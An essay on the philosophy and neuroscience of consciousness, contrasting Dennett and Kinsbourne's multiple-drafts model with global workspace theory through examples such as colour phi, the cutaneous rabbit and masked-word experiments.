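# Is there one centre of reasoning in the mind, or many parallel processes?

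## What it would mean for the mind to have a centre

Philosophers, psychologists and neuroscientists disagree about whether the mind has a centre. Some hold that what a person sees, hears and remembers comes together at one point in the brain, where she becomes aware of it and where her decisions start. Others hold that the brain does many things at once, in many places and on different schedules, and that nothing ever collects the results. People have been looking for a centre since at least the seventeenth century, but the argument took its present form in 1992, when the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne published *Time and the Observer*.

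### A driver brakes for a ball

A woman is driving down a residential street. A ball rolls out between two parked cars and she brakes. A moment later she notices a child at the kerb, about to run after the ball. Once the car has stopped, her passenger asks what happened, and she says she braked because a child was about to run out.

Where and when did she decide to brake?

A surprised driver takes about 1 to 1.5 seconds to get a foot onto the brake, though the time varies considerably with the situation. In driving simulators, an emergency stop is detectable first in recordings of brain activity, then in recordings from the leg muscles, and then in the movement of the pedal. Any of these could be considered the moment of decision. So could the moment she became aware of the ball, which may have come after she started braking. The neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet distinguished conscious sensation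 from unconscious detection of a stimulus. For purely voluntary acts, Libet (1999) reported that brain activity began at least 350 milliseconds before the conscious wish to act, and that the wish came about 200 milliseconds before the muscles moved. Critics have disputed his experiments, and his figures do not apply to her braking, which was a reaction, but they make it reasonable to ask whether she was aware of the ball before she started to brake.

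The place is no easier to find. According to Dennett and Kinsbourne, the visual system first works out that an object has appeared, then its shape, later its colour and motion, and eventually what it is, using different parts of the brain for different features. Her foot may have started to move in response to something coming in from the left, before any part of her brain had identified it as a ball.

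The two questions are also connected, because saying when a signal arrives requires saying where. Dennett and Kinsbourne take an example from the psychologist Ernst Pöppel. People react to a light 30 to 40 milliseconds more slowly than to a sound, and sound takes about that long to travel ten metres. So a flash and a bang from ten metres away should become available in the brain at the same time. But Pöppel timed people pressing a button, which is a clear point for comparing the two signals but is outside the head. Inside the head, signals pass through many places, and the flash may reach one of them before the bang and another after it, so the question of which arrived first has no answer until someone chooses a place to measure.

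The driver said she braked because of the child, but she noticed the child only after she had braked. She may be wrong about her reason. Perhaps her visual system detected the child before she noticed, and this helped to move her foot. Or perhaps she meant that a ball usually has a child nearby, which is a good reason to brake whether or not it was her reason.

### From the pineal gland to the Cartesian theater

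René Descartes placed the centre in the pineal gland, a small organ in the brain's midline that, unlike most parts of the brain, does not come in a left and right pair. Nobody then knew what it did. On his account, signals from the senses passed through the gland to an immaterial mind, which sent commands back through the gland to the body. The gland turned out to make hormones, and neither Descartes nor anyone after him explained how an immaterial thing could move a material one.

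In 1890 the American psychologist William James considered what a centre of the mind could be if it were not a soul. Suppose that every brain cell has its own consciousness, and that the consciousness a person calls hers belongs to one "pontifical" cell. All the other cells act on this one physically, so it registers the whole scene. Nobody then has to explain how millions of small feelings could add up to a big one. James saw the appeal but raised two objections. First, no cell or group of cells stands out enough, in anatomy or function, to be the centre. Second, a cell, like a brain, is made of parts. It consists of molecules, which consist of atoms, so anyone who wants a true unit must go down to a conscious atom. James also pointed out that every argument for the pontifical cell is equally an argument for the soul. He admitted that the soul seemed to him the option with the fewest logical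 difficulties, but he settled for observing only that a whole state of consciousness goes with a whole state of the brain.

In 1949 the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who taught Dennett, attacked Descartes's idea of an immaterial soul. He mocked it as a "Ghost in the Machine" and ridiculed the notion that each person sits alone in a private theatre, watching her own thoughts. Nearly everyone in the field had rejected the soul by the time Dennett and Kinsbourne wrote, but the two complained that people still pictured the mind as a theatre.

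Dennett used the term *Cartesian theater* for an imagined place in the brain where everything comes together for an inner observer to watch. He used *Cartesian materialism* for the view, held without belief in a soul, that crossing some finish line in the brain determines what is conscious and in what order. The labels are a little unfair to Descartes, who was not a materialist and who wrote that he was not in his body merely as a sailor is in a ship.

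Several philosophers have said that nobody believes in the Cartesian theatre and that Dennett was attacking a straw man. In *Escape from the Cartesian Theater*, their reply to commentators, Dennett and Kinsbourne (1992) maintained that the idea attracts even people who explicitly reject it. The neurologist Antonio Damasio agreed that it "informs virtually all research on mind and brain, explicitly or implicitly". Dennett and Kinsbourne also counted four of their sternest critics as holding fairly standard Cartesian positions. Few of those they accuse would accept that description, and whether it is fair depends largely on how much of the theatre a theorist must keep to count as a Cartesian.

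### The regress of inner observers

The oldest argument against an inner observer is the homunculus regress ("homunculus" is Latin for "little man"). It runs as follows.

1. The driver sees the ball. To explain this, a theorist proposes that her eyes and brain build up a picture of the street and deliver it to some place inside.
2. A picture achieves nothing by being there. So the theorist adds a homunculus, which looks at the picture and grasps that a ball is coming.
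3. Looking and grasping are what the theorist set out to explain. The homunculus now does both, and nobody has said how.
4. If the theorist explains the homunculus as he explained the driver, there must be a second picture inside it, and a second viewer.
5. That viewer needs explaining too, and so does every viewer after it.

A theorist can end the series of viewers by leaving one of them unexplained, but that leaves the driver's seeing unexplained too. Alternatively, the theorist can divide the viewer's work into smaller jobs for smaller systems. Dennett and Kinsbourne argue that these systems will start to duplicate work that the supposedly unconscious parts of the brain already do. The driver's visual system has already detected something round, close and moving. A central viewer would have to detect these features again, although on their account the brain needs to make a discrimination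 only once.

They call these inner observers "too-powerful homunculi", and the word "too-powerful" matters. The regress arises only if the inner observer needs all the powers of the observer it is supposed to explain. It doesn't arise for a hub made of simpler parts. For example, a unit could receive one signal about an approaching object and another about the car's speed, add them, and send a command to brake if the sum is high enough. This unit doesn't see or understand anything. An engineer could build it from simpler parts, and those from simpler parts again, until he reached cells that either fire or do not, where the series would end. This argument therefore doesn't rule out a single hub through which everything in the brain runs. Only anatomy and experiment can show whether there is one.

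Arnold Trehub, who has modelled the brain's representation of space, defended the idea of a theatre in the brain in the discussion below Eric Thomson's blog post *There is no place in the brain where it all comes together?* Trehub's stage is a system of neurons that maps the space around a person. The self is the map's point of origin and does no watching. Specialised mechanisms outside the stage detect and classify what is on it. Marcin Milkowski replied that any unexplained watcher creates a regress, even if it is not a little person, and that Trehub had stripped so much from the metaphor that almost nothing remained except a decent information-processing model. Trehub denied having stripped anything from it. His model does seem to escape the regress by giving the audience's work to simpler mechanisms, but it is then hard to see what the word "theater" adds.

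### Four things that "centre" can mean

Much of the confusion comes from a habit of using one word for four claims.

| The claim | What it would mean for the driver |
|---|---|
| There is one place in the brain where information comes together. | The ball, the street, the car's speed and the child all register in the same region. |
| There is one moment at which a content enters consciousness. | At some exact instant she went from being unaware of the ball to being aware of it. |
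| There is one channel through which thought and decision must pass. | She could not settle on braking while she was settling on a reply to her passenger. |
| There is one authoritative account of why a person acted. | Some single statement of why she braked outranks every other, including perhaps her own. |

A person can accept any of these and reject the rest.

Thomson asked whether Dennett's slogan, that there is no place in the brain where it all comes together, is about anatomy or function. He looked for anatomical evidence in Dennett's *Consciousness Explained* (1991) and found none. He also named several regions where the senses do seem to converge, including the basal ganglia deep in the brain, the reticular formation in the brain stem, and perhaps parts of the frontal cortex that prepare movement. He did not claim that consciousness is located in any of them. He reported that Dennett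 agreed, in private correspondence, that the functional claim was the one that mattered.

Thomson has a fair complaint about the wording, since Dennett and Kinsbourne reject a centre in one sentence both because nothing in the brain's anatomy suggests a general meeting place and because positing one would start the regress. But a region can receive signals from every sense without every signal having to pass through it, just as all of a country's railway lines can have a branch to the capital while most trains never go there. Dennett and Kinsbourne deny that every signal must pass through one region, and Thomson's list gives no reason to think they are wrong. A convergence zone could exist without affecting what is conscious or when.

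Conversely, contents could become conscious at a definite moment but not in a single place. The philosopher Ned Block proposed a view he called "Cartesian modularism", on which the conscious contents are those in a certain module, which may be scattered across the brain. Dennett and Kinsbourne objected that Block would have to name the property that makes those contents conscious and say how to time its onset. That is a serious demand, but it would be just as serious if the module fitted into a cubic centimetre, because spreading the module out in space doesn't remove the definite moment at which its contents become conscious.

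A single channel, which psychologists call a *central bottleneck*, is a stage of processing that can handle only one task at a time while the others wait. It doesn't need a fixed location, just as a meeting can allow only the person holding a certain stick to speak, wherever the stick is in the room. It also doesn't need to involve awareness, since tasks could wait their turn without the person noticing. Evidence against a single point of decision is also harder to interpret than it looks. Dennett and Kinsbourne cite work by Marc Jeannerod and his colleagues, in which the time people took to begin reacting to a stimulus depended on whether they answered with the hand or the voice. They call this incompatible with a single point of decision, but one decision could reach the hand faster than the mouth. They also concede that the voice might have been faster if it had been given the easier task.

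The authoritative account differs from the others most clearly in institutions, and Dennett and Kinsbourne give a good example. British and American envoys signed a truce to end the War of 1812 on 24 December 1814, but British troops who had not heard the news then fought the Battle of New Orleans. Officials of the British Empire learned of the truce on different days, up to the middle of January, and any choice of one day as the day the Empire learned of it would be arbitrary. Dennett and Kinsbourne take this to show that a real thing with real parts may have no exact moment of becoming informed. The example also illustrates the authoritative account, because the Empire had an official position on whether it was at peace, in a signed document, even though it had no such moment.

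An account can also be official without causing what it describes. Dennett and Kinsbourne recall the widespread opinion that Ronald Reagan's staff made the decisions and the president announced them. Similarly, the driver's remark to her passenger is the only explanation anyone will get, but it may have had no part in moving her foot. She may also have become aware of the ball at a precise instant and then given a false account of how she responded.

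### Access and phenomenal consciousness

"Conscious" is as ambiguous as "centre". In *Evidence against epiphenomenalism*, a commentary directed at the view that consciousness has no function, Block noted that people use the word to mean many different things, and that "aware" has much the same problem. In 1995 he separated two of the meanings, and most of the field has used his terms since. A content is *access conscious* when it is available for reasoning, report and the control of action. *Phenomenal consciousness* is what it is like for a subject to be in a state, such as how the red of the ball looked to her or how the jolt of fright felt.

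Access can arrive piecemeal. When the driver's foot moved, the ball's motion was already controlling her action, but she may not yet have been able to mention it, let alone reason about it. She may have become access-conscious of the ball over a stretch of time, gaining different abilities at different points.

Most of the dispute over a centre concerns access, that is, where contents go in the brain and what they can affect there. Both the multiple-drafts model and global workspace theory make claims about access. On the multiple-drafts model, which Dennett and Kinsbourne propose, the brain fixes contents in parallel and no version is the official one. On global workspace theory, a shared store of limited capacity makes its contents available to many specialised processes at once. Dennett and Kinsbourne disagree with Block about whether phenomenal consciousness is anything more than access.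 They hold that once someone has accounted for all of a content's effects on memory, speech and other behaviour, no other property remains that could make it conscious. Block thinks that something does remain. If he is right, there may be a fact about what seeing the ball was like for the driver at the instant her foot moved, even if nothing she could ever say, do or remember would reveal it.

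## No place and no moment: the multiple-drafts model

Dennett and Kinsbourne's own account, the multiple-drafts model, has no central place or central moment. They argued for it in *Time and the Observer* (1992) by asking why people experience events in the order they do. In a Cartesian theater, whatever arrived first would seem to happen first. On their view, the brain has to work out the order of events, just as it has to work out the shape of the ball. Dennett gave a longer version of the account in *Consciousness Explained* (1991).

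### How the model works

Perception starts with the specialised circuits that detect the ball's movement, shape and colour. Dennett and Kinsbourne call each circuit's result a "micro-taking", a small judgment that something is so. On the multiple-drafts model, the brain interprets from the start, in many small steps, whereas traditional accounts have it prepare its material first and interpret it at the end.

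Because the brain needs to make each discrimination only once, the result only has to reach the circuits that can use it, such as those that control the driver's leg. It doesn't also have to reach an inner viewer.

The psychologist Roger Shepard thought this went too far, because the brain sometimes does run through intermediate steps. In his experiments, people see a bar rotate when it has only jumped from one angle to another. If a spot flashes somewhere along the illusory path, they can say whether the bar had already passed it. Dennett and Kinsbourne accepted the correction. They replied that the brain may well work out where the bar "was" at each instant, but it does so because it has already judged that the bar rotated, and it uses the result as grounds for the next judgment. No inner observer needs to watch the bar rotate.

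Many such contents, or drafts, exist at once, and the brain keeps revising them. Dennett and Kinsbourne (1995), in *Multiple Drafts*, a reply to two later commentators, described the drafts as competing without end, so that any win is temporary. There is no editor, and the revisions come from feedback through circuits shaped by past experience, expectation and context. These circuits rank no higher than the ones carrying signals in from the senses. One of the commentators suggested that a draft stays open to revision for about 200 milliseconds on average. Dennett and Kinsbourne were willing to consider the figure but not to treat it as a constant, since an expected event might get through faster than an ambiguous one. They also objected to calling later drafts "more advanced". At any time many drafts are already decaying, and an overtaken draft may still have small effects, such as helping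 a person respond faster to something related.

What a person says or remembers then depends on a *probe*, which is any question, task or event that draws on the drafts and makes some of their content affect speech, action or memory. Dennett's example in *Consciousness Explained* is a driver who talks for miles and then finds she remembers nothing of the road. If her passenger had suddenly asked about the lorry in front, she could probably have described it, and the question might have made her remember it afterwards. Nobody asked, and the content faded, so her lack of memory doesn't show that she drove unconsciously. A probe at another time, or with another question, would have produced a different narrative.

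No narrative obtained in this way is the official one. Shepard objected that some drafts are surely more correct than others. He is right about events in the street, since a draft with a ball in it is more accurate than one with a cat, and Dennett and Kinsbourne agreed. But they claim that no later report can be the true record of what happened "in consciousness", as opposed to what happened in the brain.

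This leaves the question of which micro-takings are conscious. If none of them is, consciousness must come at some later stage, and a theorist must say how long the brain holds each scene back for possible corrections. If all of them are, it is hard to see why experience isn't a jumble. If only some are, the theorist must say what distinguishes them and when they acquire it. Dennett and Kinsbourne think all three options wrongly treat consciousness as something a content receives at a certain point. In their model, the micro-takings continuously affect one another, and contents that conflict with the rest tend to drop out. This gives experience as much coherence as it has, without a further step in which someone appreciates the result. They left the mechanism of this interaction mostly open, but a neuroscientist could fill that gap without changing the model.

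### When a signal occurs and when it says something occurred

The sentence "She fed the cat after she locked the door" mentions the feeding first, although the locking happened first. This doesn't confuse readers, because the order of the words doesn't have to match the order of the events. Dennett and Kinsbourne hold that the brain can work in the same way, so the time at which a content is present in the brain may differ from the time that the content represents.

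They illustrate this with a dream. Suppose a sleeper's brain produces the shocking conclusion first, then the middle, then the opening scene. The dreamer would find this strange only if the dream's content presented the events as running backwards, and that doesn't follow from the order in which her brain produced them.

The same is true of space. When a person looks at a large ring, each half of her visual cortex receives half of it, as two semicircles placed back to back. The brain can represent a circle without joining the semicircles somewhere else.

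The order of brain events usually does match the order of experienced events, and for some tasks it has to. A person catching a ball can't take their time working out where it was. Dennett and Kinsbourne concede this to one of their commentators. They need only the weaker claim that the first order doesn't by itself determine the second, and most of their critics grant it.

### Colour phi and the cutaneous rabbit

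If two spots a short distance apart flash in quick succession, people see a single spot that moves from one position to the other. The philosopher Nelson Goodman asked the psychologist Paul Kolers whether the moving spot would change colour gradually or all at once if the two spots had different colours.

Kolers and Michael von Grünau tried it and published the result in 1976. In the version that Dennett and Kinsbourne discuss, a red spot lights up for 150 milliseconds and, after a 50-millisecond gap, a green spot lights up nearby for another 150. People report one spot that starts out red, moves, and abruptly turns green about halfway across. The effect is called *colour phi*.

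The green light doesn't come on until 200 milliseconds after the start, yet people describe the spot as turning green on the way, before it reaches the place where the green light is. Barring precognition, the brain can't have produced the change of colour until it had registered the green light.

The *cutaneous rabbit*, which the psychologists Frank Geldard and Carl Sherrick reported in 1972, is a similar effect on the skin. Mechanical tappers on a person's arm deliver, for example, five taps at the wrist, two near the elbow and three on the upper arm, with 50 to 200 milliseconds between taps. The person feels the taps at evenly spaced points rather than in three clusters, as if a small animal were hopping up her arm. She already feels the second tap beyond the wrist.

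If the taps are 100 milliseconds apart, the second comes at 100 milliseconds and the first tap near the elbow at 500, so where she feels the second tap depends on a tap that comes 400 milliseconds later. On some trials the experimenters stopped after the wrist taps, and people felt all five at the wrist, so she is not just guessing that the taps will move.

Both effects are hard to explain if the order in which signals reach some central place fixes the order of experience. The halfway change to green would have to arrive before the green spot that caused it. A defender of the central place must therefore suppose that something alters the record before or after it arrives.

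### Orwellian and Stalinesque revision

Dennett and Kinsbourne named these two possibilities after two ways of falsifying history. In an *Orwellian revision*, a person consciously experiences one thing and her memory of it then changes, just as officials in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* rewrite old newspapers so that people lose the record of what happened. In a *Stalinesque revision*, the content changes before she consciously experiences it, so the experience itself is false, just as Stalin's show trials presented the public with false testimony from the start. The two revisions would explain colour phi as follows.

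| | Orwellian | Stalinesque |
|---|---|---|
| When the red spot becomes conscious | At once, before the brain has registered the green spot | After a delay long enough for the brain to register the green spot |
| What the person experiences | A red spot and then a green spot, with nothing in between | A spot that moves and turns green halfway |
| Where the movement comes from | The brain adds it to her memory just after the experience | The brain adds it to the material before the experience |
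| What she remembers | A movement she never experienced | The movement she experienced |
| What she reports | A spot that moved and turned green | A spot that moved and turned green |

The distinction is sound over longer periods. Dennett and Kinsbourne imagine someone tampering with a person's brain so that on Monday she remembers a woman in a hat at Sunday's party, though no such woman was there. However sure she is, she did not experience the woman on Sunday, as she would have if she had hallucinated her at the party. Plenty of evidence could separate these cases, such as what she said to the other guests.

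The whole colour phi episode takes about a third of a second, and the evidence doesn't settle whether the Orwellian or the Stalinesque account is right. Even a reaction-time test, in which people press a button as soon as they see red, doesn't decide between them. Dennett and Kinsbourne expected people to press just as quickly when a green spot follows as when none does, and too quickly for the brain to have registered green first. An Orwellian would say that these people were obviously conscious of a plain red spot. But the Stalinesque theorist can answer that the finger moved before they were conscious of anything, much as the driver's foot may have moved before she was aware of the ball.

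Changing the form of the report doesn't help either. The psychologist Gerald Wasserman pointed out that Kolers and von Grünau had their subjects match what they saw by adjusting a knob, which he thought avoided the problem. Dennett and Kinsbourne replied that setting a knob as instructed is just a more precise way of saying something. It comes at the end of the same process of judgment, so it could reflect either a false memory or a false experience. Libet, whose own experiments raise the same difficulty, preferred Stalinesque explanations because he thought they explained why a person has a single narrative.

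### The argument that no fact separates them

Dennett and Kinsbourne reject most people's first reaction, which is that one explanation must be true even if nobody can tell which.

1. Both explanations predict the same reports, including what the person says to herself.
2. Both are compatible with everything a perfect brain scanner could record. It could time the registering of red, of green and of movement to the millisecond, and the two theorists would agree on all of it.
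3. They disagree only about whether the revision came before or after the red spot became conscious. That difference is real only if becoming conscious has an onset at least as sharp as the events it is supposed to fall between.
4. There is no such onset. A content's being conscious consists in its effects on memory, speech and other behaviour, and those effects build up at different places and times.
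5. So, at this scale, there is no fact about which explanation is correct.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. Without that step, the others show only that two theories are hard to tell apart, which is common in science. The second step also depends on the fourth, because a brain scan could settle the matter if anyone knew what to look for.

To defend it, Dennett and Kinsbourne ask what could mark the onset. They accept that something distinguishes conscious events from unconscious ones, which they call "property K". Kinsbourne's own candidate is that a content becomes conscious when it joins a temporarily dominant pattern of activity in the cerebral cortex. But this has no threshold. In metacontrast, a disc flashes, a ring that fits closely around it follows, and people typically report seeing only the ring. The disc's content might join the dominant pattern briefly and fade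 before it leaves a reportable memory. Whether the person saw the disc and forgot it or never saw it would then depend on whether the content lasted long enough, and there is no principled way to say how long that is.

If some other property has a sharp onset, they say, someone must give a reason for treating it as the mark of consciousness rather than as one more event in the brain. Announcing that certain events "glow in the dark" doesn't supply that reason. The editor of the journal that published their article suggested that a simple thought, such as thinking of a pink elephant now, surely begins at some instant. They replied that the brain has to put even this thought together. It may produce "pink" and "elephant" in different regions at slightly different times and then join them. The person can't say whether "pink" becomes conscious before or after the joining, because the thought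 seems simple to her either way.

Clark, one of the commentators, did not see how Dennett and Kinsbourne had ruled out discovering a functional property that puts experiences in an absolute order. I think this is the weak point, or at least the place where evidence could matter. Dennett and Kinsbourne say that consciousness is nothing more than a content's effects. If those effects turned out to arrive together, so that a content became available to speech, memory and deliberate action within a few milliseconds, they would supply a finish line that a theorist could accept without believing in anything beyond the effects. The fourth step therefore relies on the effects being spread out in time, and later experiments on the timing of awareness bear directly on whether they are.

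### Verificationism and facts that nobody can find

William Lycan, Robert Van Gulick and others accused Dennett and Kinsbourne of *verificationism*, the doctrine that a statement has no factual content if no possible observation could count for or against it. Most philosophers gave it up decades ago, for good reason. A particular dinosaur either sneezed on a particular morning or didn't, even if no evidence survives.

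Dennett and Kinsbourne accept a limited form of operationalism, the view that a thing is defined by the procedure for detecting it. In their version, *first-person operationalism*, the procedure is the subject's own. They deny that a person could be conscious of a stimulus if she never, even for a moment, believed she was. A patient under a sedative may wince and talk during an operation and remember nothing the next day. The model still allows that she was conscious, because the contents affected what she said and did at the time. It excludes only experiences that make no difference to the subject at all.

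They have a reason for treating consciousness differently from dinosaurs. Everyone knows what the dinosaur's sneeze would have consisted of. It is much harder to say what the Orwellian's lost experience of two separate spots would consist of, once both sides agree about all the brain events. In *The Message Is: There Is No Medium*, a reply to four philosophers who had discussed his book, Dennett said that his verificationism could be overruled only by a ground for insisting that something really seemed a certain way to a person when her own judgments left the matter open.

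An objector can say that the person was aware of the experience at the instant she had it, and lost it an instant later. The philosopher Susan Hurley answered that this assumes consciousness comes in separate instants, each complete in itself, which is what is in dispute. She is right, but the opposite view can't be assumed either, and nothing in this argument forces someone who already believes in such instants to give up that belief.

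Dennett and Kinsbourne also reject the charge that they make experience unreal. They say that experiences happen in the brain at real times, and that we can date them within limits, just as we can date when the British Empire learned of the truce.

The philosopher Owen Flanagan thought that neuroscience might yet find the missing fact, citing Francis Crick and Christof Koch's proposal that cells firing in step, about 40 times a second, are a key mechanism of consciousness. Dennett replied that such a mechanism can't time anything more finely than the 25 milliseconds between pulses, and that any plausible competition between contents would take much longer, perhaps several hundred milliseconds. Only the second point helps him, because 25 milliseconds is fine enough to order events in colour phi, where the two spots come on 200 milliseconds apart. For his argument to work, the competition must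 be slow and have no clear finish.

He also doubted that a more precise instrument could, even in principle, find the moment when something becomes conscious. He had begun to compare consciousness to fame, and he asked whether Jack Ruby became famous before Lee Harvey Oswald died. Millions of people watched Ruby shoot Oswald on live television, and the times are well known, but nothing more we could learn about that day would answer the question.

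### Block and phenomenal consciousness

Block objected that the argument assumes what it needs to prove, namely that the subjective consists entirely of judgments. In his view, people know about phenomenal consciousness by being acquainted with it. If phenomenal consciousness is more than access, some of the brain's representations of the red spot may have it while others lack it. The Orwellian and Stalinesque explanations would then differ, whatever the person went on to say or do.

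Dennett and Kinsbourne responded by asking how anyone would find out which representations have phenomenal consciousness. Asking subjects brings back the original problem, because their reports fit both explanations. Watching her own brain through a scanner during the experience wouldn't help a person either. She would still have to rely on her judgments about how things seemed, and Block has said that phenomenal consciousness involves more than judgments. Van Gulick hoped to use brain activity that scientists independently knew to accompany phenomenal consciousness. But someone would first have to identify that activity, and the only evidence is, again, what people judge and report.

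Block could accept all of this, because it shows only that his extra property would be extremely hard to study, not that it doesn't exist. Dennett and Kinsbourne can't answer him by repeating that nothing remains beyond a content's effects, since he denies exactly this.

Dennett tried to make the denial look less natural. People tend to think that a pain first has an awful quality and that they then react to it. He thinks this reverses cause and effect, and that the awfulness consists of the reactions. His example is the cuteness of babies. Short faces and big eyes probably trigger a deep-rooted tendency to care for the young, in birds and horses as well as people. It seems unnecessary to add a separate quality of cuteness that appears in the mind and makes the adult coo. The example is persuasive about cuteness, but it is less clear whether it carries over to the redness of a spot or to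 severe pain, and someone who doubts that it does will want more than an analogy.

The word "judgment" also raises a difficulty. Two lines can look unequal to someone who knows they are equal, so how things seem to her can't be the same as what she believes. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker suggested that by "judgment" Dennett must mean a state that has content but that the person need not endorse. Dennett agreed, as he has to, because on his model the brain contains many competing contents and no single subject inside to endorse one of them.

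### Who is a Cartesian materialist?

The philosopher Michael Tye said he knew of nobody who endorsed Cartesian materialism and wondered why Dennett went to such trouble to refute it. Dennett answered that he had been ironic when he called it the view nobody holds, and had meant that few would admit to it.

Dennett could name two people who more or less endorsed Cartesian materialism. Michael Lockwood declared himself a Cartesian materialist in an essay on Dennett's book. Bruce Mangan proposed that consciousness is a particular physical medium in the brain. On his view, light on the retina is not yet in that medium, and a person has the visual experience when the information enters it. Dennett thanked Mangan for stating the view clearly, though Mangan didn't say which tissue the medium was.

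Dennett then applied the point to Tye and Shoemaker. Both believe that there are real facts about how things seem to a person, beyond her dispositions to react. But many processes in the eye and brain respond to colour without affecting how things seem to her. So Dennett argues that Tye and Shoemaker need some medium in which a content counts as part of how things seem to her, and a moment when it arrives there. Tye had said that he was not committed to a single place in the brain, but Dennett thinks this helps him no more than it helped Block.

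So the view has at least some open defenders, and the complaint that Dennett invented it is wrong. His charge against everyone else is an inference about what they ought to believe if they worked out the details. That inference depends on the claim that facts about seeming require a sharp point of entry, and Tye or Shoemaker could reply that seeming has vague boundaries too. But they would then concede most of what Dennett and Kinsbourne say about colour phi.

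### What the model says about the driver

On this model, the driver's braking began when the circuits that detect motion affected the circuits that control her leg. Nothing had to approve the movement first, and her brain could still be identifying the ball and the child while her foot was moving.

Her passenger's question was a probe, and he asked it after the car had stopped. By then the draft most able to affect her speech included a child, so she mentioned the child in her answer. If he had shouted "What's that?" while her foot was still moving, she might have said "Something on the left" or "A ball", and might have remembered the episode differently as a result.

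Suppose she remembers seeing the child before she braked. If she actually noticed the child a full second after braking, her memory is wrong, and something she said or did in that second might prove it. If the gap was a fifth of a second, Dennett and Kinsbourne would say there is no fact about whether she experienced the events in the right order and misremembered them, or experienced them in the wrong order.

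The cause of the braking is a separate matter. Signals from the child either did or did not reach the circuits controlling her leg before her foot began to move. These are ordinary brain events, which happen at particular times.

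## A shared stage without a spectator: global workspace theory

The multiple-drafts model has many processes running in parallel, with no single place where their results come together. Four years before Dennett and Kinsbourne published it, the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed an alternative in *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness* (1988). In his theory, too, specialised processes do most of the mind's work unconsciously and in parallel. But they share a small store, the *global workspace*, and whatever enters it becomes available to all of them at once. On this theory, a person is conscious of whatever is in her workspace.

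### From the blackboard to the workspace

Baars borrowed the design from computer science. In the 1970s a group at Carnegie Mellon University built Hearsay-II, a program for understanding speech. Each of its modules dealt with one thing, such as sounds, words or grammar. The group couldn't run the modules in a fixed order, because clear sounds can help to identify a word, which can then help to identify a muffled sound. So they gave the modules a shared area of memory called a blackboard. Each module wrote its guesses there, and other modules read the ones they could use and added their own.

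Hearsay-II could keep many rival guesses on its blackboard at once, but Baars's workspace holds content from only one coalition of specialists at a time. The coalitions compete for access, and the workspace *broadcasts* the winner's content to all the other specialists. Some of them can use it, and what they produce may win the next round and be broadcast in turn, so a train of thought is a series of broadcasts.

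The French neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene has been developing a brain-based version of the theory since the 1990s. In his Collège de France lecture *Qu'est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux* (2026), he asked what makes a driver, but not her car, aware that the low-fuel light is on. The car's systems are separate, so one can register the low fuel while the others carry on unchanged. The driver can use the same fact to look for a petrol station, work out how far she can get, or complain to her passenger. According to the theory, being aware of the light means having that information available for all these uses.

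### How neurons could make a workspace

When people are conscious of something, they can judge it, memorise it, act on it or talk about it. Yet the brain has no single area to which all the others send signals. *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks* (Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux, 1998) proposes that the workspace is a population of neurons scattered through the cortex. These neurons have long fibres that reach distant areas, and they receive signals from similar neurons there. They are especially common in the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, and in part of the parietal lobe, further back. They link the circuits for perception, movement, long-term memory, evaluation and attention.

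Wiring of this kind exists, at least in monkeys. Dehaene cites a review of tracer studies in macaques by Nikola Markov and colleagues, which found a core of frontal, parietal and temporal areas with 92 per cent of the possible connections between them. The anatomy doesn't show that the brain uses this core as a workspace, because the same connections could carry broadcasts or many separate exchanges at once.

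Dehaene and Naccache (2001), in *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness*, set two conditions that a content must meet before it can become conscious. Neurons must represent it by firing, and those neurons must have connections both to and from the workspace. The first condition explains why people can't introspect on how they locate a sound. The brain uses the difference in when the sound reaches each ear, but the information about those differences is held in the lengths of nerve connections, which no neurons fire to represent. The second explains why people can't become aware of the brain-stem circuits that control blood pressure, since those circuits lack the two-way connections with the workspace.

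A content that meets both conditions must still set up a loop. The neurons that represent it excite workspace neurons, which send back signals that amplify the original activity. If that activity is strong enough and lasts long enough, the two groups of neurons keep each other active even after the stimulus has gone. Otherwise the activity dies away. Intermediate outcomes are rare because the loop reinforces itself. The theorists call the sudden, self-sustaining spread of activity *ignition*. The active workspace neurons also inhibit the other workspace neurons, which keeps other contents out. Dehaene and Naccache expect that a pattern must stay stable for at least about 100 milliseconds to become conscious.

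### One word, seen and unseen

In experiments that Dehaene and Naccache describe, people decide whether a number is larger or smaller than five, for example by pressing a button with the right hand for larger and the left for smaller. Just before each number, another number flashes up for a few hundredths of a second. A mask, such as a row of random letters, immediately replaces the flashed number and stops people from seeing it.

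Suppose the hidden number is the word NINE.

1. The word's image falls on the retina, and signals travel to the visual cortex at the back of the brain.
2. The signals reach a region further forward that responds to written words. Dehaene, in *Reading in the brain*, calls it the visual word form area.
3. Other circuits register what the word means, including that nine is more than five.
4. The motor cortex begins to prepare the right hand.

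All four steps can happen without the person seeing the word. Brain recordings show the preparation in the motor cortex, and people respond faster when the hidden number is close in value to the visible one. Yet they do no better than chance at saying whether a hidden word appeared.

When the mask follows the word, a short burst of activity passes through each stage. It may excite the workspace neurons briefly without igniting them. Its influence on the person's hand disappears within a few hundred milliseconds. If asked what she saw, she says she saw only the mask. When the word stays up for 40 or 50 milliseconds, some people report glimpsing something but losing it before they could describe it.

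Without the mask, the same short flash has a much longer effect. In monkeys, cells that respond to faces fired for about 50 milliseconds after a masked face, but for up to 350 milliseconds after an unmasked face shown for the same length of time. According to the theory, this longer firing gives the loop time to form. Activity rises sharply in the parietal and frontal cortex and strengthens the visual response to NINE. The person can now say the word, remember it a minute later, or decide to ignore it.

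She can also miss a word that would normally be easy to see. In the *attentional blink*, two targets appear in quick succession, and people who are still processing the first often fail to see the second. Claire Sergent, Dehaene and a colleague recorded brain activity during this task. For about 180 milliseconds, the visual response to a missed word was large and almost identical to the response to a seen one. Only the seen words later produced strong parietal and frontal activity.

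This led the theorists to divide unconscious contents into two kinds. In *Conscious, preconscious, and subliminal processing*, Dehaene, Changeux and colleagues (2006) took the word "preconscious" from Freud and defined the categories as follows.

| Content | Signal | Attention | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subliminal | Too weak or too brief | Present or absent | It fades without ignition, even if the person is looking for it. |
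| Preconscious | Strong enough | Occupied elsewhere | It stays active in the sensory areas for a few hundred milliseconds. It may enter the workspace when there is room, or something else may overwrite it first. |
| Conscious | Strong enough | Directed at it | It ignites, and the person can keep it in mind and report it. |

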